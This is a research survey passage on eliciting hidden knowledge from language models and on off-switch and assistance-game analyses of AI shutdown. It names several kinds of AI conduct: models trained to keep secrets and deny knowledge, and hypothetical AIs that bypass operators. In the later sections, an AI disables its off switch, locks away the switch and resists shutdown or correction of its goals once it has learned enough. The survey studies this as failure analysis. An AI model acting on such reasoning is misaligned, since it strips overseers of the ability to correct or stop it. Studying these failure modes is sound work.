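Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a language model represents as true without using human labels. They searched its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Their method used pairs of opposite statements and relied on the fact that exactly one statement in each pair is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a later paper on eliciting latent knowledge, cites the result among the evidence that models often represent relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

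Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected that properties other than truth are also consistent across a statement and its negation. A character in a story who believes a statement presumably disbelieves its negation, so a search for consistency could find her opinion instead of the truth. The same applies to what a human judge would believe, so consistency alone can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

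Mallen and colleagues (2023) made such methods easier to test by training "quirky" models to give wrong answers when a cue is present. The experimenters know the right answer and when the model will give a wrong one, so they can check whether a method recovers the right answer. More recently, *MechELK* (2026) includes these models among its tests and describes them as retaining latent knowledge of the correct answers.

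### Getting secrets out of models

More recent experiments train models to keep specific secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions in its prompt but refuses to reveal them. These are written in Base64, a code that writes text as a string of letters and digits. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then has to guess the secret.

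The most effective methods needed no access to the model's activations. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and the user's gender. They worked much less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it, though asking for it in another language helped.

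Tools that read activations usually helped the auditor too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. This should be less of a problem for the SmartVault, because the predictor can't produce the right footage without taking the theft into account.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. The training data had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the other model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after a passage. None of the examples used activations from a model with an implanted secret.

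The oracles nevertheless recovered some of Cywiński's secrets. They identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool for reading activations, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. On three of four auditing tasks, they matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. The exception seems to be the hidden instruction, where starting the model's answer for it had worked better.

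An activation oracle is much like ARC's reporter. It reads a network's activations and learns from questions whose answers are already known, so success on those questions doesn't guarantee success on others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can give an oracle blind spots for specific concepts, which could be the ones an auditor is looking for.

The same paper mentions a related method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, in which one component describes activations in words and another reconstructs them from the description. Researchers can check a reconstruction without knowing the true answer to any question. But a description could be good enough to reconstruct the activations and still mislead a human reader.

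### Testing honesty

A more capable model isn't necessarily more forthcoming. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the accuracy of a model's beliefs separately from its honesty about them, and larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways of making models honest in several settings where the models state things they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. According to a short summary of the study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65%.

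The researchers also asked models to judge whether their own earlier statements were lies. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would score 0.5. The summary gives scores of 0.82 to 0.88.

Such results are hard to interpret unless the model believes the opposite of what it says. If training makes a model claim that the sky is green, the model may still represent the sky as blue, or it may have changed its belief or picked up a verbal habit. *Did you lie?*, a study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the models researchers use for these tests can't be shown to hold the hidden beliefs. A post about the study, also called *Did you lie*, describes a survey of seven families of such models and reports only limited evidence of hidden beliefs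 for most of them. This casts doubt on earlier failures to detect lies as well as earlier successes. Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 new models and used each one's written reasoning to check whether it held the hidden belief.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models with secrets planted for research. The models often make false claims about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the information. The researchers started with 960 questions generated by a language model and chose 90 test questions that one of the censored models tended to answer inaccurately. They matched these with more than 1,500 facts extracted from an uncensored model's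 answers and checked with another model.

In ten attempts at each question, the smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts before general honesty training and 73% after it. The training examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model can't have learned the facts from them.

Another successful method presented the question as part of a document in which a "Chinese AI" has just given the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give a better one. This also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked well for exposing planted secrets, but here it made the two main models less honest. Showing a model 16 truthful answers to other questions helped, but so did showing it ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness, so some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship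 rather than by making the model more honest. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

Detecting the falsehoods was easier than preventing them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as though another system had written it, the model classified it almost as accurately as an uncensored one. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

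A lie detector can be used only on what a model asserts. According to research on Anthropic's alignment blog, a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, an operator who asks the SmartVault whether the diamond is in the room may get a truthful "yes" and still not learn that the AI has locked the owner out.

### Facts that nobody can check

Researchers can score these methods because they know the answers, since somebody chose the word "gold" and many people know what happened at Tiananmen Square. ARC's question about the diamond is just as easy to understand, but the true answer may depend on an event people lack the concepts to describe, like the attack that exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors. Nobody could then label the training example or grade the reporter's answer.

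The difference matters because some of the most successful methods may work by getting a model to imitate someone better informed. An "Unbiased AI" can repeat what candid, knowledgeable people have written about the protests. In ARC's terms, the model could be a human simulator that simulates a different human, and it will be right wherever somebody knows the truth. But it would have nothing to imitate if asked about a theft that no person could understand, because nobody has written an honest account of one.

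Casademunt and colleagues found some evidence that more than imitation is involved. They trained simple probes on ordinary factual statements paired with instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate, and the probes could also detect false answers about censored topics. The censored models therefore seem to represent whether their statements are true. But a representation of what well-informed people believe would give the same result, since what those people believe is true for every fact in the test.

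*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with supervision of varying quality and telling it how good the supervision is each time. After training, the model would be told to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But even the best supervision in training would come from a limited evaluator, so the model might learn to answer as if an exceptionally careful person were judging it, instead of reporting everything it represents.

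Experimenters could get closer to ARC's problem by taking all the training labels from people or weaker models that lack some concept, then testing the reporter on cases where that concept determines the answer. Cywiński's hidden-instruction experiment has part of this design, since the auditor couldn't decode Base64 itself, but it could understand the instruction once another method revealed it. Even a stricter version could test only concepts the experimenters have, so they would have to assume that a reporter that passes will also be truthful about things nobody understands.

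## How uncertainty about human preferences can make an AI accept shutdown

An AI that honestly reports everything it represents may still refuse to shut down. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley proposed giving it a reason to shut down by leaving it unsure what people want.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share one payoff, but at the start only the person knows what determines it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write θ for what the person wants. At each step both players act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward *R*, which depends on θ. Together they try to maximize

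$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the AI, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The person knows θ, but the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Older papers call such games "hidden-goal" problems or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

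Developers usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People rate the AI's responses, and the AI learns to produce responses that get high ratings, so a response that fools the rater is rewarded as much as a good one. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the AI gains nothing by fooling them and has a reason to ask questions when it is unsure. But the designers must still decide which possibilities θ covers and how likely each one is. This brings back the pointers problem, because θ has to represent something the person values in terms that the AI can use.

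### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces shutdown to an assistance game with a single decision. The AI is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be negative. It can take the action without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. The person knows *U*, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

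A rational person allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the larger of *U* and 0. This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, whatever *U* turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the AI thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

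Suppose the hospital's system is considering the heavy dose, and the nurse knows whether the patient mainly wants comfort or would rather stay alert. Suppose also that the dose is worth +3 if the patient wants comfort, −2 if the patient would rather stay alert, and 0 if it isn't given. The system assigns a probability of *q* to the patient wanting comfort. At *q* = 0.6, giving the dose at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If the system waits, the nurse allows the dose 60% of the time and stops it otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The difference of 0.8 is the harm the system expects the nurse to prevent.

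The advantage of waiting over acting is 2(1 − *q*), the harm of a wrong dose (2) times its probability (1 − *q*). This advantage is 0.2 at *q* = 0.9, 0.02 at *q* = 0.99 and 0 at *q* = 1, so a system that is certain the dose is good gains nothing by waiting.

Even a small loss from asking can outweigh such a small advantage. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) as showing that the result requires human feedback to be free. If finding the nurse delays treatment and loses 0.05 points, the system will ask at *q* = 0.9 but not at *q* = 0.99.

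Uncertainty produces this incentive only if the nurse's press is evidence about *U*. If the nurse pressed the switch on the toss of a coin, waiting would be worth only half as much as acting, and the system would have as much reason to avoid the nurse as any other random cause of shutdown. An AI that is unsure of its goal but cannot learn more about it behaves exactly like an AI whose fixed goal is the average of the possibilities. In this game the press is the only evidence available, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

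Designers could strengthen an AI's incentive to accept shutdown by making it less certain about human preferences, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for a customer whose preferences the robot can observe only roughly. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but, beyond a certain point, less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will be harder to secure for an AI that makes complicated decisions.

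### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. People wouldn't want the car to show the toddler an off switch, because the toddler might press it when the car should keep driving.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a person who makes the wrong choice with some probability *p*. If the nurse is like this, waiting is worth 3*q*(1 − *p*) − 2*p*(1 − *q*), and acting is still worth 5*q* − 2. Waiting is better than acting only while

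$$q < \frac{2-2p}{2+p}$$

For a nurse who errs 10% of the time, the limit is about 0.86.

| Probability *q* that the dose is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the nurse never errs | Value of waiting, if the nurse errs 10% of the time | Best choice with the nurse who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −1.80 | 0.12 | −0.08 | Switch itself off |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.54 | Wait |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.12 | Wait |
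| 0.90 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.41 | Act |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.67 | Act |

The more confident the system is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. At *q* = 0.99, it bypasses any nurse who errs more than about once in 150 decisions.

Acting and waiting lead to different results only when the person presses the switch. The AI should therefore act without asking if the good it expects to lose through mistaken presses is greater than the harm it expects correct presses to prevent:

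$$P(\text{good})\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{good}) \times \text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{bad}) \times \text{loss}$$

This condition follows from Wängberg and colleagues' proof and holds whatever the AI believes about *U*. Their printed theorem has a slip in the formula for waiting, but the proof has the correct one. The person may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

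Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err most when little is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 1, the nurse wrongly stops a good dose about 5% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one about 12% of the time. The system will then wait until *q* reaches about 0.93. For an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they also derive the advantage of waiting over the better alternative:

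$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

The quantity π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the AI's best guess. An AI is therefore easiest to correct when it is very unsure of that value and the person's decisions depend strongly on it.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI uses a machine-learning model to estimate a person's utilities from what they communicate. The AI never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities. A learning method that produces a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, could therefore lead an AI to disable its off switch.

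Perhaps an AI shouldn't always obey someone who makes mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders can earn more reward than one that follows every order, if the person isn't rational. This is a fair argument for some disobedience, since a nurse who presses the wrong button would want the system to ignore it. But the argument requires the robot to have the right beliefs about the person's preferences, and the nurse can't tell from the system's behavior whether it is correcting a slip or is mistaken about the patient.

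### When the AI's model is wrong

People need an off switch most when something has gone wrong with the AI, but the off-switch result assumes that the AI gives the truth some probability. Suppose the hospital's engineers never considered that a patient might want to stay alert, so the system assumes the heavy dose is worth either +3 or +1. It is still uncertain, but under both values giving the dose is better than stopping. Waiting for a perfectly rational nurse is worth exactly as much as acting, and if there is any chance that the nurse will stop a good dose by mistake, acting is worth more. If the nurse does press the switch, the system can only interpret it as a mistake.

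*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a programmer gets a sign wrong. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore slightly better than the safe one when θ is 0, but worth a disastrous −50 when θ is 1. Because of the error, the AI's code has 2 + 52θ instead. The AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the person recommends.

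Carey supposes that one AI in ten has this fault. The AI then causes the disaster in 5% of games, which loses an average of 2.5 points per game, while the most anyone can win is 2. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty AI ignores the order to shut down. (Hard-coding the AI to obey that order raises the expected payoff to 0.9, as long as it can't avoid situations where someone can give the order.) More evidence about the person doesn't help either, since the faulty AI would choose the risky action even if it knew θ exactly.

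Milli and colleagues proposed a test for such faults. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the person from then on. Carey's counterexample is an AI whose model treats two different actions as one. The person repeatedly chooses the better action, which confirms the AI's predictions, but after the trial the AI always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore that order. This is an ontology problem because the AI's world model lacks a distinction that matters to the person, and accurate predictions hide the gap, as they did for AIXI-atomic.

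Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior, reward function and list of actions. This seems right, and it limits how much an AI's uncertainty can help. An AI with a roughly accurate model of people may accept many ordinary corrections because it is unsure, but people most need the button when the AI's model is badly wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a value learner with a small, separately verified shutdown module, and doesn't conclude that value learning should be abandoned.

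### When each side has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows and also knows *U*. Garber and colleagues relax this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI helps someone delete files. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the person knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

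| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. The person can't see which code it is, so their best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan is worth 1 on average. The best plan is to run the old-version code without asking and ask only about the new-version code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from running old-version code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused. The AI therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

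If the AI could tell the person which code it had, asking would again be the best policy. The person would allow the code only when it matched the system, so the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. But a more limited improvement in communication can make the AI defer less. They construct games where allowing the AI one more message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

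Giving the person more information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks before running code. When the person can see the whole number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

These plans earn the person the highest possible payoff, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in the model may not include everything the person cares about. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice. A person who can't see what the AI sees also can't distinguish a helpful bypass from a malfunction, and people are likely to want an off switch for an AI that knows things its operators don't, like the one running the SmartVault.

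### Learning from people without obeying them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this theorem supports deference less than it appears to.

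Neth adapts an example from Russell in which an AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and following her answer is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is worse than booking without asking when ε is greater than about 1.2%.

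Suppose ε is 2%. Good's theorem still holds, so Rob has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer. But if she says no, Rob will still expect the booking to be worthwhile and will make it anyway, because her refusal is fairly likely to be a mistake and a good hotel would help her much more than a bad one would hurt her. Good's theorem gives an AI a reason to learn from people, but no reason to accept an answer when it thinks the answer is probably wrong or that following it would lose too much value.

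Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to write down the correct utility function, because the AI would defer to people who knew better. But if people's answers can mislead the AI, whether it defers depends on its prior over human preferences, and Neth sees no reason to think that the right prior is any easier to specify than the correct utility function. Russell describes a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI with a strange enough prior might carry it out without asking.

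Neth also questions whether an AI would choose to learn. Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may turn down free information because it could be misleading. Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is too demanding for large problems, so real systems will at best approximate it. An AI that knows it might update badly can sometimes serve its own goals better by avoiding the information.

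The argument from misleading answers is the more troubling one, because it applies even to an AI that reasons perfectly. Designers could avoid the other problem by not building AIs with unusual attitudes to risk, although Neth points out that many people are cautious in this way and may want an AI that respects their caution. Neither argument shows that an AI will usually refuse to defer, and Neth allows that Rob might defer to Alice most of the time. But this falls short of the provably beneficial AI that Russell hopes for, and a single failure could be irreversible.

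### An assistant that learns what to build

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games mainly in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and the AI also needs a realistic model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem, based on the video game *Minecraft*. A person builds a house from blocks in a space measuring 11 by 10 by 10, and an AI assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. Both players gain a point each time a block is correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

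A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can earn the reward itself.

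Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to plan by searching through possible sequences of actions. Training required simulated people, so the researchers recorded five people building houses and tested eight models of how such people behave. The best models for training combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Models that simply pursued the goal as well as possible built much faster than real people and were bad at predicting what real people would do.

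With one of these simulated people, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper built about 3%. In a study with real players, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone.

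The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This resembles what the off-switch game predicts, because the assistant treated the person's action as evidence that it had misjudged the goal. But the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would let a person switch it off, because players can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing.

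The assistant also had advantages that a designer couldn't count on elsewhere. Its training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, and the scoring rule was always correct, so it never faced the faulty prior or reward function that concerns Carey and Neth. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which could read a description of the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing unless it also fooled the judge.

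## Fully updated deference: why acceptance may end once the AI has learned enough

Outside the off-switch game, an AI could also learn what people want by watching them, questioning them or reading their messages. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an AI that has good reason to accept shutdown but has the chance to learn more about what people want first.

### A nurse walks towards the switch

People usually want to switch off a faulty AI because they think it has the wrong goal, and designers would like the AI to accept shutdown for the same reason. To represent the possibility of a wrong goal, Yudkowsky gives the AI a meta-utility function, ΔU, which is a probability distribution over candidate utility functions with a rule for updating it on evidence. In his example, ΔU assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidates, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and no single outcome comes close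 to satisfying all three. The AI also believes that people left to themselves will achieve fairly good outcomes as measured by whichever candidate is right.

In the hospital, the three candidate goals might be the patient's comfort, her alertness and the longest possible life. The system begins to favour comfort and gives the heavy dose. Then a nurse walks towards the switch. The system concludes that comfort was the wrong goal and assigns a 50% probability to each of the other two.

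The system now has five options. In the made-up scores below, 1 is the best it could do if it knew the right goal, and a negative score means a worse outcome than no treatment.

| What the system does | If alertness is right | If long life is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps aiming at comfort | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Aims only at alertness | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Aims only at long life | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
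| Compromises between the two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shuts down and leaves care to the nurses | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Shutting down wins. The nurses are less skilled than the system, but they will pursue the goal that is actually right, while a compromise has to suit both. In general, let *m* be the outcome of the best compromise, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what people would bring about if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

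$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_2(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(m) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(v_3)$$

This condition can fail. If the two remaining candidates were "make paperclips" and "make staples", an AI could fill half the universe with each, and would probably do better on average than people, who want modest numbers of both. A realistic ΔU would cover far more possibilities, which makes it harder to find one outcome that suits them all. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander illustrates this by supposing that people could want a million different things. People's actions would then need only a tiny correlation with the AI's true goal to be better than the AI's own guess.

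### The sixth option

Yudkowsky then adds another option. The AI avoids shutdown, gathers evidence until ΔU has narrowed as far as it can, and optimizes the result.

If the hospital's system can learn for certain which goal is right, it will eventually score 1.0, minus a deduction for the effort of keeping the nurse from the switch, any harm to the patient in the meantime, and the chance that the attempt fails. Resisting scores higher than shutting down as long as this deduction is below 0.3.

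Learning doesn't have to be perfect for resisting to be the better choice, either. Suppose the cost is 0.1 and the system might settle on the wrong goal, which scores −0.4. Resisting is still better if the system expects to pick the right goal more than about 86% of the time.

Adding more candidates to ΔU makes the compromise worse, but it lowers the score for learning first only by making the learning take longer. Wide uncertainty therefore favours shutdown only when the AI has to act on what it already knows.

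One reader of the argument pointed out that people who switch off an AI will probably repair it and turn it on again, so the nurses won't be working alone for long. The score for shutdown should therefore include help from the improved version. If that raised the score from 0.7 to 0.95, resisting would be worthwhile only if it took less than 0.05 off the AI's own score. This makes shutdown considerably more attractive, but only if the AI expects the repaired version to do well by one of the goals on its own list. If the engineers intend to give its successor a goal that isn't on the list, the AI has no such reason to cooperate.

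### Why the prospect of learning matters now

The sixth option does well because, by Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. If *e* is the evidence the agent will see and *a* the action it then takes,

$$E_e\Big[\max_a E[U \mid a, e]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a E[U \mid a]$$

The left side is the expected value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing at once. Looking can't lower the agent's expected score, because the agent can always ignore the evidence and choose as it would have anyway. In the off-switch game, this gave the AI a reason to consult a person. Here it gives the AI a reason to stay on, because shutdown would end the learning. In the hospital, knowing the right goal raises the best available score from 0.7 to 1.0, so the information is worth up to 0.3, and the system will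 give up at most that much of its score to keep the nurse from the switch.

An AI that plans ahead can resist before it has finished learning, because it compares whole courses of action, including "stay on, learn, then act". Yudkowsky also gives a more general reason, which is that a Bayesian's present estimate of anything is the average of the estimates it expects to have later. If the hospital's system expects to conclude that it should run the ward itself, whatever the evidence turns out to be, then it already believes this. People can foresee that conclusion, so a sufficiently capable AI presumably can too.

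While the system is unsure, it may still ask questions and avoid doses it can't reverse, so it may not act in every way as though it had finished learning. But it can be cautious about doses and still lock the door to the room where the switch is.

### The goal at the end of the learning

How much harm the AI's resistance does depends mainly on what the AI ends up optimizing, so Yudkowsky compares two utility functions. The fully updated target, *T*, is the single utility function the AI in effect optimizes once it has updated ΔU on all the evidence it can reasonably get. The intended values, *V*, are what the designers want optimized, idealized as a utility function.

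If *T* matches *V*, designers can let the AI learn at any speed. They wouldn't have to program it to be careful. If they told it that the world is fragile and that it would do better after another month of study, it would wait, because waiting would serve its goal. Alexander calls such an AI a sovereign, meaning one so good that nobody ever needs to stop it. He adds that nobody realistically expects to build one at the first attempt. Designers need to be able to correct the earlier attempts, in which *T* differs from *V*.

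Alexander illustrates the difference with an AI whose ΔU has gone badly wrong. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its builders are horrified, but they think it might let them switch it off, because they would then fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour, and the AI cares more about colour than about paperclips. Instead, the AI asks them their favourite colour. When they answer red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

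The people in this story could offer the AI only information, which it could get by asking them. Everything else they wanted was missing from the AI's list of possible goals.

A subtler version could happen in the hospital. Suppose the engineers define "long life" as the number of days the patient's heart keeps beating, and the system learns from her habits and remarks that long life is the right candidate. *T* now counts those days. The patient wants to go home, even if she will die sooner there, and the nurses would let her. While the system was unsure which goal was right, it could expect the nurses to serve that goal fairly well. Now it can calculate that their plan will stop her heart several months sooner, so it has the same reason to resist them as if the engineers had programmed it to maximize those days from the start.

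Getting *T* to match *V* requires more than teaching the AI facts. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates learning about the world from the procedure that derives a utility function from what the AI has learned. Even a badly misaligned AI will learn about the world, because knowledge is useful. Aliens would presumably use the same rules of probability as people, but they would need a different procedure for the AI to find alien values. Designers might also have to define "human" in advance so that the AI could find the people in its world model. This makes ΔU depend on ontology identification, and on the pointers problem if what those people value has no clear counterpart in the AI's model.

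In his exchange with Russell, which Alexander published, Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to give an AI even a very simple conditional goal, such as making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, so that it looks at some snow and then makes paperclips. Russell objected that this holds at most for systems based on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero still rely on old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky granted that designers can train some systems to pursue crisp goals in a game whose rules they know completely. But he said they still can't make such a system pursue actual paperclips, which it would have to infer from what its webcam shows.

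### Changing the rule by which the AI learns

If engineers notice that ΔU is heading for the wrong *T*, the natural response is to change ΔU. The AI has a reason to prevent this too, because it evaluates the change by the utility function it expects to end up with, and a replacement that leads to a different utility function will usually score badly. The system that counts heartbeats would treat an engineer who wants to redefine "long life" just as it treats the nurse at the switch.

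Alexander compares an uncertain AI to someone told to maximize whatever is written on a sheet of paper in a sealed envelope. This person welcomes hints about what the paper says. If the owner tells them that it doesn't mention paperclips, they will stop making paperclips. But they have good reason to stop anyone from replacing the sheet. People who correct the AI may be giving it a hint about its goal or trying to replace that goal, and ΔU makes it receptive only to hints.

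Any agent that learns values faces this difficulty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that such an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. When the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, Armstrong finds that designers can remove the incentive to manipulate. The hospital's system, for example, wouldn't try to talk the patient into wanting whichever goal was easiest. But an agent that learns honestly under one rule can still object to a different rule.

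### Three repairs that fail

Uncertainty would keep the AI accepting shutdown if the AI never expected to resolve it. Yudkowsky considers three ways to arrange this and finds that each undermines the AI's reason to shut down.

The nurses score 0.7 in the example because they would do one thing if alertness were the right goal and something else if long life were. If the AI believes this, it can find out which goal is right by watching what they do. Designers could try to build ΔU so that the AI believes no observation can reveal the right goal, but that belief would contradict the reason the nurses score 0.7.

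The designers could instead have the system believe that the nurses would behave the same way in both cases, so that it would learn nothing from watching them. The nurses' one way of caring for the patient would then have to score 0.7 on both goals. The system could probably provide that care itself, or something better, so its best compromise would score at least 0.7 rather than 0.4, and it would gain nothing by handing over.

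The remaining possibility is that the AI's uncertainty has nothing to do with people and no evidence can resolve it. Such uncertainty gives the AI no reason to consult people, and once it has learned all it can, it will treat the average of the remaining candidate goals as a fixed goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized.

Perhaps people could keep their knowledge secret until the AI was off. For example, the nurses might keep the patient's wishes in a locked drawer and open it only after shutdown. The system couldn't learn from their behaviour in the meantime, and it would have good reason to let them take over. This seems to meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions while the drawer stays locked. But it would be hard to keep a secret from an AI far more capable than its operators, and the more the secret matters to the AI's goal, the more effort the AI will put into finding it out.

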